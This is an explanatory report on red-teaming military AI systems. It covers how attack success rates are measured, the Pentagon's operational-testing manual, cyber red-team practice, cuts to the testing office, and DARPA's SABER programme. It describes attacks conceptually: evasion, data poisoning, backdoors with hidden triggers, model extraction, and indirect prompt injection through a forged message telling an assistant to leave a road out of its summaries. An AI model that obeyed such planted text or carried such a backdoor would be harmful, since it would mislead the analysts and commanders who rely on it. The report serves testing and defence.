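# Red-teaming of AI systems for government and defence: operational testing, reproducibility and audit trails

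## What red-teaming, operational testing and audit trails are

Red-teaming means attacking one's own system or plan as an adversary would, to find weaknesses before a real adversary does. The group that carries out the attack is called the red team. AI red-teaming applies this practice to an AI model or to a whole system that contains one. Armed forces combine it with operational testing, in which testers try a complete system with its real users in conditions close to those of its intended use. The officials who must approve the system and the inspectors who review it later have usually not seen the tests, so they depend on the audit trail, a protected, time-ordered record from which an outsider can reconstruct what the testers did, who did it and what the results were.

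### From war games to computer security

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the "red" in red-teaming to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. By the start of this century, the US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) had red teams for submarines, missile defence and war plans. The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers to the department, reviewed these teams in *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), and its chairman called the record "mixed at best". Some teams lost their independence, and others had too little contact with the people whose work they were challenging. The organisers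 of Millennium Challenge, a large military experiment in 2002, promised the opposing force some free play but then controlled events so that it had none. The board judged the result more a demonstration than an experiment.

Computer security took up the idea early. In 1974 the US Air Force published an attack study of Multics, then the most secure operating system on the market. Karger and Schell (2002) looked back on their work for the study in *Thirty Years Later*. Honeywell, the manufacturer, had at first declined to improve the system's security because it thought it was good enough, and the Air Force wanted evidence to the contrary. The two men planted a trap door, a hidden way in, on a development machine at MIT, and Honeywell unknowingly shipped it to a computer in the Pentagon's basement. Although the published study contained a hint about the trap door, nobody found it for about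 a year. The improvements that followed earned Multics a government security rating of B2 in 1985. According to a guideline catalogued by IATAC, a Pentagon information-security centre, the government required penetration testing (an authorised attempt to break in) for that rating and the two above it.

AI developers were instead used to benchmarks, which score a system by its average result on a fixed set of test items with known answers. A red team chooses each attempt based on the last, and a single success may be enough because it shows that the failure can happen. In *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) describe the aim of AI red-teaming as coverage, a full view of the ways in which a system can do harm, but concede that the field lacks a coherent theoretical foundation. It therefore has no agreed standard for when a team has searched enough. Benchmarks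 have a worse problem in defence, where the datasets researchers use to study attacks are inadequate for simulating operational ones, according to a committee advising the US Air Force (National Academies, *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions*, 2023).

### An invented system and the ways to attack it

Suppose an army flies a small drone along a road to look for military lorries. An object detector, a model trained on labelled photographs, draws boxes around the vehicles in the video and files a report on each. At the ground station, a language-model assistant combines those reports with messages from neighbouring units into a summary for a human analyst. The assistant can also order a second flight, which makes it an AI agent, a system that takes actions as well as producing text. The system under test is all of this, from the camera and the training photographs to the radio link,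 the assistant's permissions and the analyst.

An enemy can alter the detector's inputs, for example by putting netting or paint on a lorry so that the detector may miss it or label it a bus. Specialists call this evasion. The attacker needs access only to the scene in front of the camera, not to any computer. In a well-known experiment, researchers altered a stop sign so that a model classified it as a speed limit sign.

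Poisoning happens earlier, while the model is still learning. The attacker adds photographs to the training set or changes the labels on existing ones. Crude poisoning makes the detector worse at everything, and a test on photographs held back from training can reveal the damage. A backdoor is harder to find because the detector works normally except that it ignores any lorry carrying a certain mark. Karger and Schell had planted a similar trap door in Multics, which only a password or key would set off, so that routine quality checks would not find it by chance. The National Academies committee considered it intractable to test for every possible trigger. It proposed that testers simulate a backdoor, make the model fail on purpose, and check whether a separate monitor detects the failure.

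Extraction attacks target the model. An attacker who can submit many pictures to the detector and collect its answers learns something about how the model works, and may be able to build a rough copy to practise attacks on. Related attacks recover facts about the training data, which here might show what the army has photographed and where.

The assistant is vulnerable to agent hijacking, in which an enemy plants instructions in material the assistant reads to make it act on the enemy's behalf. A forged message from a neighbouring unit might contain a line telling the assistant to leave the northern road out of its summaries. The assistant receives both its orders and the material it reads as text, and has no reliable way to tell them apart. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, classifies the technique as indirect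 prompt injection and lists it under loss of availability, integrity and privacy.

Attackers can still break into AI systems in ordinary ways. An intruder who controls the ground station doesn't need to fool a detector, and the committee thought that such conventional threats often outweigh the new ones. The two kinds of threat differ when the owner tries to repair the system. A programmer can often correct a faulty line of code and prove that the hole is closed. Vassilev and colleagues point out that no comparable proofs exist for the machine-learning methods in common use, and engineers adopt defences because they appear to work. A new attack may defeat those defences. If a red team fails to break the detector, that shows only that the attacks it tried did not work.

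### Threat model and access level

A threat model is a statement of who the attacker is, what they want, and what they know and can reach. For the drone, one threat model might be an infantry company with netting and paint that has watched the flights for a month. Another might be a foreign intelligence service with a stolen copy of the detector. These attackers require different tests, and a good result against the infantry company is no evidence about the intelligence service. The rules of engagement are the written agreement on what the red team may attack, how and when it may do so, and who can stop the test. They also limit what the test can show. If they forbid jamming the radio link, the test yields no information about jamming.

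Access level is how much of the system the testers may see. White-box testers see everything, including the model's internal parameters and its training data. Black-box testers can only submit inputs and look at outputs. Grey-box testers have partial access, so they might know the model's design but not its parameters. White-box tests represent the worst case, while black-box tests come closest to an ordinary outsider's position.

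Military red teams worked with different levels of access long before AI, and the Defense Science Board called access a "control variable". The US Navy's programme for finding weaknesses in its missile submarines, which began in the early 1970s, depended on access to the details of the submarine programme. By contrast, one Missile Defense Agency project gave small groups of young officers and civilians no classified information and asked them to devise countermeasures with commercial software and electronics. Several of their devices worked in flight tests.

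How much access a realistic attacker would have is disputed. The National Academies committee found that existing research concentrates on attacks that need unimpeded access to the model, and thought these unlikely to be practical against Air Force systems behind normal protections. But it also observed that attackers can develop an attack on a more accessible model and then use it against the protected one. If such attacks transfer well, white-box tests, which give the red team full access to the model, are more realistic than they seem. In either case, a red team's failure to find problems means little unless the reader knows what access the team had.

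### How the definition of success changes the rate

Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that meet a stated definition of success. It is the standard metric across the research literature, according to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026). The definition does a great deal of the work. Suppose the red team paints 20 camouflage patterns on lorries and flies the drone past each of them ten times, 200 passes in all. The same flights, with invented numbers, support all of these rates:

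| What counts as a success | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The detector misses the lorry in at least one video frame of a pass | 150 of 200 passes | 75% |
| The detector misses the lorry for a whole pass | 30 of 200 passes | 15% |
| A pattern hides the lorry for a whole pass at least once in ten | 12 of 20 patterns | 60% |
| A pattern hides the lorry in more than half of its passes | 2 of 20 patterns | 10% |
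| The analyst never learns of the lorry | 4 of 200 passes | 2% |

A manufacturer could accurately quote 2% and a critic 75%. Giving each pattern ten attempts accounts for the entire difference between 15% and 60%. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the probability that at least one of *K* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt therefore has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

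*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines work by Huang and colleagues on jailbreaks, which are methods of getting a chatbot to comply with requests it should refuse. Huang and colleagues had reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own method and 0.31 for a rival, but their method had 392 responses to choose from for each request and the rival had one. In another experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues put 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to a version of Meta's Llama 2 model 50 times each, and obtained at least one successful response for 83% of them. Chu and colleagues, who wrote the requests, had reported 31% for the same model with a single try. Repetition plainly explains much of this gap, but it may not explain all of it, because the two teams used different judges and the later team set the model to answer more randomly.

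The relevant success rate depends on the threat model. The single-try rate applies if an enemy can get only one forged message to the drone's assistant. If the enemy can send messages all week, the chance that at least one works is much closer to the best-of-fifty rate.

A person or a model also has to judge whether each attempt succeeded, and with chatbots the judge is often another model. Chouldechova and colleagues work through an example in which two systems are equally vulnerable, at 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge's mistakes are mostly false alarms on the first system and mostly misses on the second. The requests can also be flawed. One set of 160 supposedly harmful requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps.

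### Developmental and operational testing

Developmental testing takes place during design and construction, and checks a system against its specification. To test the detector, engineers run it on held-back photographs and count its errors to measure precision, the share of its boxes that really contain a lorry, and recall, the share of lorries that get a box. They can usually raise one by letting the other fall. Which matters more depends on the system's purpose, so someone has to decide that purpose even for a laboratory test. The National Academies committee noted that a targeting mission may need high precision, because a false box could mean a strike on the wrong vehicle, while surveillance may need high recall.

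Operational testing examines the system under realistic conditions, such as with the detector mounted on a drone flying in rain and a tired analyst reading the summaries. Each connection between the parts gives an adversary another place to interfere. Testers can also see whether a weakness in the model affects the mission. It may have no effect, and a mission can fail even when the model works well.

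Suppose ten lorries are heading for a bridge, and the drone's mission is to warn the bridge's defenders in time. Netting hides four of the lorries from the detector, but the analyst sees six boxes in a row, recognises a convoy and sends the warning. The attack on the model succeeds, but so does the mission. On another day, the detector finds all ten lorries, but a forged message has led the assistant to file the sighting under routine traffic. The analyst has forty summaries to read and reaches that one after the lorries have crossed. The mission fails, but the detector's results for that day would not reveal the failure because the detector worked correctly.

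The rate of mission failure can therefore be higher or lower than the success rate of attacks on the detector. Majumdar and colleagues criticise AI red teams for concentrating on flaws in the model and neglecting the system around it. One practical reason for this focus is that a team can attack a model thousands of times in an afternoon but fly a drone past a lorry perhaps twenty times. But the warning succeeded because of the analyst, even though the detector missed four lorries, and the National Academies committee found that the effect of attacks on people and AI working together "has not been well understood".

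### Repeating, reproducing and auditing

To repeat a test, the same team runs it again on the same system to see whether the result holds. To reproduce it, a different team follows the written description, using its own equipment, to see whether it gets the same result. In an audit, an outsider examines the record, without running any tests, and decides whether it supports the claim.

A test can pass one of these checks and fail another. If a faulty judge scores the attempts, the team can repeat the test every week and get the same wrong number. A field trial in a particular snowstorm can't be repeated under the same conditions, but an auditor can still follow it if the record is good. A language model can give different answers to the same input, so a team that repeats a test has to compare rates over many runs. The system may also have changed between tests. If the army replaces the assistant's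 language model, the old results describe a system it no longer uses, and the red team has to start again.

For an audit, the record has to let the outsider identify the exact version of the system and the testers' access to it, and follow each attempt from input to verdict. They should be able to trace every finding (one recorded weakness, with its evidence and judged severity) back to the attempts behind it. They should also be able to recount the results by a different measure. An official who cares about the analyst rather than single video frames should be able to use the record behind the 75% figure to calculate the 2% figure, without another flight. The record also has to be kept where the attacker can't alter it. Multics recorded when each file last changed, but Karger and Schell rehearsed their attack on a duplicate machine, then carried it out on the real one and erased the evidence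 from those dates.

Records detailed enough to recalculate a success rate are uncommon. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published studies often define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the accompanying code. They had to rerun an experiment by Huang and colleagues because the logged data were not detailed enough to show why Llama 2 had appeared more vulnerable under some settings than others. In the rerun, the success rate stayed near 0.2 under almost every setting with one try per request, and the large increases appeared when they counted the best of 49 tries.

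## The Pentagon's rules for operational testing, and what they take from cyber red teams

The US military has had written rules for the operational testing of AI since December 2024, when the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation issued *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). Congress created the director's office in 1983 because lawmakers lacked an independent view of how weapons performed in realistic conditions. By law no weapon system can go into full production without the office's approval, according to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office*.

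The manual covers operational testing and live-fire testing. Live-fire testing once meant shooting at a vehicle or ship to find out whether it and its crew would survive. The Pentagon now counts cyber and electronic attacks among the threats a system may have to survive, so the manual puts its instructions for attacking AI models under live-fire testing.

The rules concentrate on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. They exclude generative AI, which produces text or images, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. The department promised to add both once test procedures mature. In the invented drone system described earlier, the manual therefore covers the detector that looks for lorries but not the language-model assistant that summarises its reports. General software-testing rules still apply to the assistant, but the AI rules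 do not cover attacks in which an enemy hijacks it with a forged message.

The manual was still in force in July 2026, when the Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, showed it with no recorded changes. By then, the exclusion of generative AI had lasted 19 months. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* kept by DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university, also shows no newer version of the parent instruction.

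### Who must do what, and when

Most of the duties fall on the programme manager, who runs the purchase and deals with the developer, and the operational test agency, which is separate from the developer and plans and carries out the tests. Live-fire organisations plan and carry out the tests of survivability. A working group connects these parties and must include AI experts. The director's office keeps a list of programmes it oversees directly, and the director must approve any departure from the manual for those programmes.

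Before a contract is signed, the Department of Defense's manual has testers advise the programme manager on what the developer must provide, including the training data, the model's design and parameters, and access to the developer's computing environment. These contract terms largely determine how much access the testers get. Without them, the testers may end up with only black-box access.

The programme's test strategy comes next and must contain a data card for each dataset, covering where the data came from and how people labelled it, and a model card setting out what the model can and can't do. It must also name the performance measures, such as precision and recall, and describe how testers will evaluate the people and the machine working together.

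During the tests, the manual allows testers to examine the model alone, but requires them to examine it with the other components, on the hardware it will use and with its operators. For the drone, they would have to check whether the detector still works after engineers have compressed it to fit the aircraft's small computer. They would also have to check whether the analyst can predict what the system will do and notice when it behaves strangely. These requirements answer some of the criticism that AI testers look only at models.

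### Keeping the test data from the developer

A developer who has seen the test questions can tune a model to them, so the manual divides the data into four sets:

| Dataset | Purpose | Do developers see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers train the model on it; testers may not use it to judge operational performance | Yes |
| Validation | Developers check the model's learning and adjust its settings | Yes |
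| Test | Developers and testers assess the finished model on the same examples | Yes |
| Independent test | Testers judge how the model copes with realistic, unfamiliar and faulty inputs | No |

The independent set must share no item with the other three. It draws on existing military planning scenarios and should grow over time. The programme manager and the test organisations appoint a trusted agent to help maintain the test data. If all the drone's training photographs were taken in summer, the independent set might include photographs of lorries in snow. However, the set may be partly or wholly synthetic, so independence from the developer does not guarantee realism. The rules are also ambiguous on an important point, because a later clause requires testers to withhold "the test datasets" for independent testing, although developers are supposed to share one of the two sets with that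 name.

### Attacks and retesting

The manual's rule on adversarial attack, which is only a few lines long, requires live-fire testing to include data poisoning, interrogation (questioning a model to obtain information), evasion, extraction and "counter-AI techniques", which the manual doesn't define. Testers must also consider how the data, the model and the sensors create new ways to attack the system.

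The Department of Defense's manual sets no number of attempts, no access level for the attackers and no definition of a successful attack. One programme could try a single camouflage pattern and another a thousand, and both could claim to have tested evasion. Two risk assessments, one tied to the mission, help determine how much testing a programme needs, and for general procedures the manual refers testers to companion manuals on software and survivability. The glossary defines extraction as retrieving information or features from data with AI techniques, which describes an ordinary use of AI better than it describes the theft of a model.

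The manual gives more attention to retesting. The test plan must state when, how and how often developers train the model, and whether they train it during the test. It must also track versions of the model and data and identify the tests needed after each round of training. Retesting matters even when the data stay the same because, according to the manual, each round of training can still produce a different model.

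After the system enters service, a monitoring plan must identify changes in its design or surroundings that may require new tests, such as a new sensor, a new data source or a change in the threat. Testers must also help to detect data drift, the gradual divergence between the data the system now receives and the data it was trained on. The programme manager, not the manual, sets the criteria for when retesting becomes compulsory, and also has to keep the programme on schedule.

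The record that these rules produce should let an outsider find out which version of the model the testers used, which data were synthetic and how the simulators were set up. Testers must also document unexpected behaviour. But the manual does not tell them to log every attack attempt, and nobody can recalculate an attack success rate without a record of the failed ones.

### The developmental guidebook and the CDAO frameworks

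Operational testing comes late in a system's development. For the earlier stages, government test teams have the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which is advisory, unlike the manual. It mainly contributes an explanation of why older methods fail. Testers of conventional equipment try a selection of conditions and infer what will happen between them. This is harder with a computer-vision model, which may have hundreds of millions of parameters with no plain meaning, and whose output can change after a small change in the input. If the model detects a lorry at 200 and 400 metres, it will probably detect one at 300, but testers can't be as sure of this as they could with a radar whose physics they understand. Developers also change their models often, so test results go out of date quickly.

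The guidebook's remedy is to involve testers while the model is still being developed, when they can influence the requirements and the plan for using the system. It also recommends formal methods, which are mathematical proofs that a system has a stated property, to supplement physical tests. Like the manual, the guidebook leaves generative AI and most of reinforcement learning to a future edition.

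The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the Pentagon's AI office, had published frameworks for writing a test strategy in April 2024, and the guidebook devotes a section to them. The frameworks divide the work into four areas: the model, its integration into the larger system, its use by people, and operational testing. This helps testers locate failures that a test of the model alone would not reveal, such as the missed warning at the bridge.

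### How the military tests a system against hackers

Pentagon testers already have a more detailed procedure for testing systems against hackers than any of these documents gives for an AI red team. During development, the Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), a manual that took effect that February, requires teams independent of the developers to attack the system, the developers to repair it, and the teams to attack it again before any official authorises it to run on military networks. The manual applies to all of the department's systems, and these tests do not replace operational testing.

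Operational cyber testing has two stages, described in the operational test office's April 2018 procedures. In the first, the cooperative vulnerability and penetration assessment, testers work openly with the people who run the system. They read its documentation, inspect the equipment, interview staff, scan for known flaws, try weak passwords and check which flaws an intruder could exploit. They aim to list the system's weaknesses as completely as possible, and the programme should repair the serious ones before the second stage.

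In the second stage, the adversarial assessment, a red team attacks a military unit that is using the system on a realistic mission, to test whether the unit can still do its job. The red team copies the methods of a particular adversary, as described by intelligence agencies, and the unit's own defenders try to stop it. Trying every flaw listed in the first stage would be thorough but would not show what that adversary could achieve.

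Before a red team can do this work, the National Security Agency must certify its skills and procedures, and US Cyber Command must accredit it to operate on military networks. Both are required because a careless team could damage a live network or be mistaken for a real intruder.

The red team and the system's owner agree the rules of engagement before the attack starts. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) is a position paper mainly from the Software Engineering Institute, a Pentagon-funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University. It describes these rules as covering the scope, the threat model and the testers' legal position. The rules also set limits to prevent accidental damage and determine who will disclose a weakness, and when.

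A neutral control group, often called the white cell, supervises the exercise. Its members know what both sides are doing. They enforce the rules, can pause or stop an attack, and make sure that the defenders can tell the red team from any real intruder. If an attack would be too dangerous to complete, the red team can show that it has reached the equipment's controls, and the white cell then tells the operators to act as though the equipment had failed.

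The final report describes the effect on the mission. The Department of War's manual already requires this in developmental tests, where testers must measure whether a system can prevent, detect and contain an attack, and recover from it in the time the mission allows. For the drone unit, it would be useful to report that the intruders went unnoticed for six hours, that the unit needed another two to restore its video, and that the bridge received no warning in that time. It would mean less to a commander to read that the red team "obtained administrator rights".

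### Whether AI red-teaming belongs to cyber red-teaming

Sinha and colleagues argue that testers should treat AI red-teaming as a specialised form of cyber red-teaming. Most AI systems are models surrounded by ordinary software, and an attacker will use whichever part is weakest, so a team that attacks only one of them doesn't behave like a real adversary. Cyber red teams also have decades of experience with rules of engagement, threat models and shared tools, and they have already adapted to large changes such as cloud computing.

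As evidence that the two groups work separately, the paper draws on a review of 99 publications on AI red-teaming and 69 on cyber red-teaming. None of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported the preparatory agreement with the owner, a scan of the system, an analysis of its vulnerabilities or an attack on its conventional software. Military red teams publish little about their work, so a review of publications can't show how often they already attack AI.

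Sinha and colleagues acknowledge an opposing view, that AI is fundamentally different from other software and needs its own institutions, including separate centres for reporting flaws and separate reward schemes for people who find them. Supporters of this view worry that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a young field. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers don't respect the boundary between AI and other software. Components that are safe individually can also be unsafe in combination, and careful controls can make a secure system out of insecure parts. This is a good argument for testing the whole system together, but it doesn't settle who should employ the testers or where they should report flaws. The paper also doesn't offer a trial in which a merged team found more flaws than two separate ones.

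Sinha and colleagues also concede that many AI weaknesses, unlike most flaws in conventional software, have no known repair. Researchers have studied images that fool classifiers for over a decade, with little progress against them. Cybersecurity has a few similar cases. Spectre, a family of flaws in modern processors, has no general fix, and the protocol that directs traffic between internet networks is insecure but too widespread to replace. Engineers block known attacks and add other layers of protection, and Sinha and colleagues recommend the same for AI. The owner should assume that the model will sometimes fail and design the rest of the system to limit the harm.

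Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red teams look too narrowly at models and should learn from cybersecurity, which partly supports the case for a merger. But they also complain that cybersecurity has turned red-teaming into a purely adversarial exercise, when its older purpose was to challenge the assumptions behind a plan. Their version follows a system through seven stages, from the first idea to retirement, and starts by asking whether the problem needs AI at all.

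A cyber red team attacking the drone would ask how to blind it or break into the ground station. Majumdar and colleagues would also want someone to ask, before the army buys the drone, whether a few soldiers with binoculars could watch the road more reliably. An adversarial assessment can't answer that question, because by then the system exists and testers working under the rules of engagement don't question its purpose. So a merger would extend testing beyond the model, but testers would still focus on finished products. The guidebook's advice to involve testers early partly addresses this, though it assumes that the programme will use AI.

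### Which cyber practices transfer

Cyber rules of engagement work well for AI systems if they also state how many attempts the attackers get, how many queries they may send to the model and who decides whether an attempt succeeded. Each of these can change the measured success rate. The control group can stay almost unchanged. Reporting by mission effect may be even more useful for AI than for networks, because a model makes some mistakes without any attacker, and a commander needs to know which mistakes affect the mission.

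The order of the two stages makes sense for AI too. Testers with full access can look for weaknesses in the detector first, and a red team with an enemy's more limited access can then try to exploit them in the field. But part of the first stage has no equivalent, because scanners compare software with a catalogue of known flaws and no such catalogue exists for the parameters of a newly trained model. Copying a real adversary is also harder while there are few recorded attacks on military AI. Sinha and colleagues criticise AI red teams for guessing at threats without supporting intelligence, but merging the teams will not by itself produce that intelligence.

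Cyber red team certification carries over only in part to AI testing. A certified team has shown that it can attack a network competently without wrecking it, but it may not be able to poison a dataset or design a camouflage pattern. Manual 5000.101 requires AI expertise in the group that plans the tests but sets no qualification for the people who attack the model.

One successful break-in usually proves that a hole exists, and a red team can demonstrate it in an afternoon, but an attack on an AI model may work only some of the time. If a netting pattern hides a lorry on 10% of passes, and the passes are independent, there is a 59% chance that it will fail on all of the first five. The testers would need 29 passes for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. A field exercise with a certified red team, a real unit and a fixed end date may not have time for 29 passes with each pattern,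 so the testers also need laboratory runs or simulation.

The cycle of attacking, repairing and attacking again transfers least well to AI systems. After a software repair, the red team can repeat its attack to confirm that the repair worked. Developers can retrain the detector on photographs of lorries under the red team's netting, and that netting may stop working, but slightly different netting may still hide the lorries. The retrained detector is also a new model and may have become worse at finding lorries in rain, so the testers have to repeat tests that the old one passed.

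Sinha and colleagues suggest a way to record this. Cybersecurity has one catalogue for general types of weakness and another for flaws in specific products. In a similar system for AI, "camouflage can fool the detector" would be a weakness that stays open for as long as the detector is in use. Each camouflage pattern that works would be a separate finding, which the developers could close. An official reading the record would then see that closing every finding had not removed the weakness.

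Reporting a weakness to one developer doesn't ensure that others act on it. Sinha and colleagues cite researchers who found a way to extract training data from language models and told OpenAI, which patched the flaw. Google later released models with the same vulnerability.

### The cut to the operational test office

On 27 May 2025, less than six months after the manual took effect, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office that wrote it. His memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), left the office with 30 civilian posts, including at most one senior executive, and 15 military staff, and ended its contractor support within seven days. Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of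 weapons. He put the saving at more than $300 million a year. The office had cost about $377 million, according to CBS News.

The memorandum does not give the headcount before the cut, and other sources disagree about it. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) put the staff at 94, including 82 civilians, while CBS News counted 118 civilians. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the cut a year later. Citing that review, Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported that authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, but the unit-by-unit table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to only 89 posts before the cut. Some sources may have counted people and others posts, which would explain part of the difference.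 The office lost between 63% and 76% of its civilians, depending on the starting figure.

It later recovered some of them, and by January 2026 it had 45 authorised civilian posts. The unit that runs cyber assessments had gone from ten to five and then up to nine, while the land warfare unit had gone from 19 to four and then up to only five.

The office also shortened its oversight list from 265 programmes to 173, partly because some programmes had finished testing or the Pentagon had cancelled them. But the remaining staff told GAO that they each had more programmes to oversee and sometimes lacked expertise in them. They also lost access to test data for about two months because the contract with the company that managed it had stopped. GAO concluded that the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortcomings had risen, but it did not identify a weapon for which this had happened.

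Hegseth's case rests on speed. In November 2025 he announced that the Pentagon would accept more risk in buying weapons to reduce the risk in operations. The argument has some force, because troops who wait years for equipment are in danger too, but it depends on the office's delays having done more harm than the faults it caught would have. By May 2026 the Pentagon had given Congress no analysis to justify the cut, according to a letter published by the Office of Sen. Elizabeth Warren (2026). Robert Behler, who led the office during Trump's first term, doubted that 30 people could carry out its legal duties. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the cut "reckless and damaging". *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the office's plans to oversee tests of the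 Golden Dome missile defence system had partly prompted the order.

By the end of July 2026 the office had also removed its annual reports, including old ones, from public view. A defence official explained that adversaries could use AI tools to build profiles of American weaknesses from them, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The concern is plausible, since a machine can combine many harmless details quickly. But the reports were unclassified, and anyone who wanted to copy them had already had years to do so. Their removal mainly affects outsiders who want to check whether the military's tests were adequate.

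The same office is responsible for Manual 5000.101 and would have to write the promised rules for generative AI. The manual makes the CDAO responsible for guidance on AI test methods. The CDAO's responsible-AI division, which works in a related area, had filled three of its ten posts in February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), and officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation.

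## DARPA's SABER programme: attacking autonomous vehicles in the field

Manual 5000.101 tells testers to attack military AI systems but largely leaves the methods to them. In March 2025 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, began the SABER programme to develop such methods. DARPA plans to have a red team attack a self-driving ground vehicle, and later a drone, in realistic field conditions, then pass the team's tools and procedures to the military's regular testers. It set out this plan in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), its solicitation for bids from companies.

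SABER covers discriminative models (those that interpret data), such as the lorry detector in the invented drone system. Like the manual, it leaves out generative AI. In an interview for SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, the programme manager, Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, said industry was busy red-teaming language models and was not looking at the older kind of machine learning used in battlefield systems.

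### Why laboratory results could mislead

DARPA accepted that attacks on AI models can work, citing evidence dating back to 2014 that someone who controls a model's input can manipulate it (*SABER*, the programme's web page). But it objected to the conditions of the experiments, because in most of them the researchers could read the model's parameters and had complete control over the data it received.

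A researcher in a laboratory can fool the lorry detector by computing a small change to one photograph and giving the altered file straight to the model. An enemy beside the road can only change the lorry or its surroundings, and paint or print may not reproduce the computed pattern accurately. The drone then films the lorry from a changing distance and angle, in whatever light and weather there is, and the camera processes the picture before the detector receives it. The enemy also has to find a way to learn about the model before computing the pattern, a step most studies skip.

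DARPA concluded that the research gives an upper bound on how well these attacks work, and that nobody knows how close a real enemy could come to it. This is reasonable for a single attack, which will rarely work better in rain than on a clean image file, but it doesn't limit what an enemy could do to the whole system. A military system in service also has sensors, a store of training data, a process for retraining the model and a link that sends new versions to the vehicles. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), a presentation to prospective bidders, Bastian marked eight points along this chain where an attacker could interfere. According to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), he was particularly concerned that an enemy might combine several of them.

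Laboratory results can therefore make a system look more or less vulnerable than it is. The Pentagon may reject useful equipment because of attacks that would fail outdoors, and DARPA noted that published vulnerabilities might already be making the department reluctant to adopt AI. The Pentagon may also buy equipment whose model has passed every test but whose training data an enemy can alter. Bastian complained that testing had been "overly focused on the model", and Majumdar and colleagues made a similar complaint about generative AI.

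### Who attacks, and with what access

DARPA divides the participants into three groups. Contractors develop the attack techniques, and one of them combines all their work into a single toolkit. The developers of the vehicles and drones, called the blue teams, lend their systems and support the experiments. A government team, which may include staff from national laboratories and research centres, designs the exercises, carries out the attacks and measures their effect. The contractors and the government team form the red team.

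DARPA's solicitation has the government team both carry out the attacks and evaluate them, using a score that measures the team's own performance. A cyber exercise separates these jobs by using a neutral control group. A vehicle's speed is easy to measure honestly, but it is harder to be neutral about what to count as a cost or how much weight to give it. DARPA has not said who will make those decisions.

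DARPA will not give the attackers any access in advance, such as passwords, the model's parameters or backdoors in the sensors, so they have to find their own way in as part of the attack. It qualified this 19 days later in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). The red team will receive general information about each system, and the experiments will compare white-box, grey-box, black-box and "hidden-box" access. DARPA does not define "hidden-box" access, but it answers a question about "no box" access, which usually means that the attacker can't even submit inputs to the model.

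The comparison between access levels could be the most useful part of the programme, because it could help settle the dispute over how realistic white-box tests are. Suppose an attack designed with full access slows the vehicle by 40%. If a team without that access still slows it by 35%, laboratory studies are a good guide to the danger. If the team manages only 5%, protecting the model's parameters may matter more than making the model harder to fool. DARPA would have to report results separately for each access level to show this, and it has not said in its public plans whether it will.

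### Which attacks count

The red team can use four routes, often in combination:

- Physical attacks change the scene in front of the sensors.
- Adversarial-AI attacks use knowledge of how models fail to design inputs that mislead them.
- Cyber attacks break into the computers that hold the data or the model.
- Electronic warfare uses radio waves, light or other electromagnetic energy to disturb the sensors.

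DARPA calls a sequence of such steps an "AI kill chain". In one example, an intruder gets into the training data store and alters the data so that the retrained model performs badly in one environment but still well on test ranges. An ordinary operational test could easily miss this. SABER might also miss it, because the poisoning has no effect unless the developers retrain the model on the altered data. DARPA told bidders that it would test poisoned data but could not guarantee that the blue teams would use it for retraining.

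Whatever the route, an attack counts only if it does its damage through the AI components. DARPA's documents give these examples:

| Attack | In scope? |
|---|---|
| Break into a system to copy its model, then use the copy to improve another attack | Yes |
| Alter the model or its sensor data so that the vehicle steers wrongly | Yes |
| Take control of the steering directly, without attacking the AI | No |
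| Launch a cyber attack on the blue team's command-and-control computers | No |

The rule separates the risk that AI adds from the risk that any computerised vehicle has. An intruder who takes over the steering could do the same to a vehicle without AI, and the Pentagon already has cyber tests for that. Without the rule, the red team might spend all eight weeks of experiments on conventional break-ins and learn nothing about AI.

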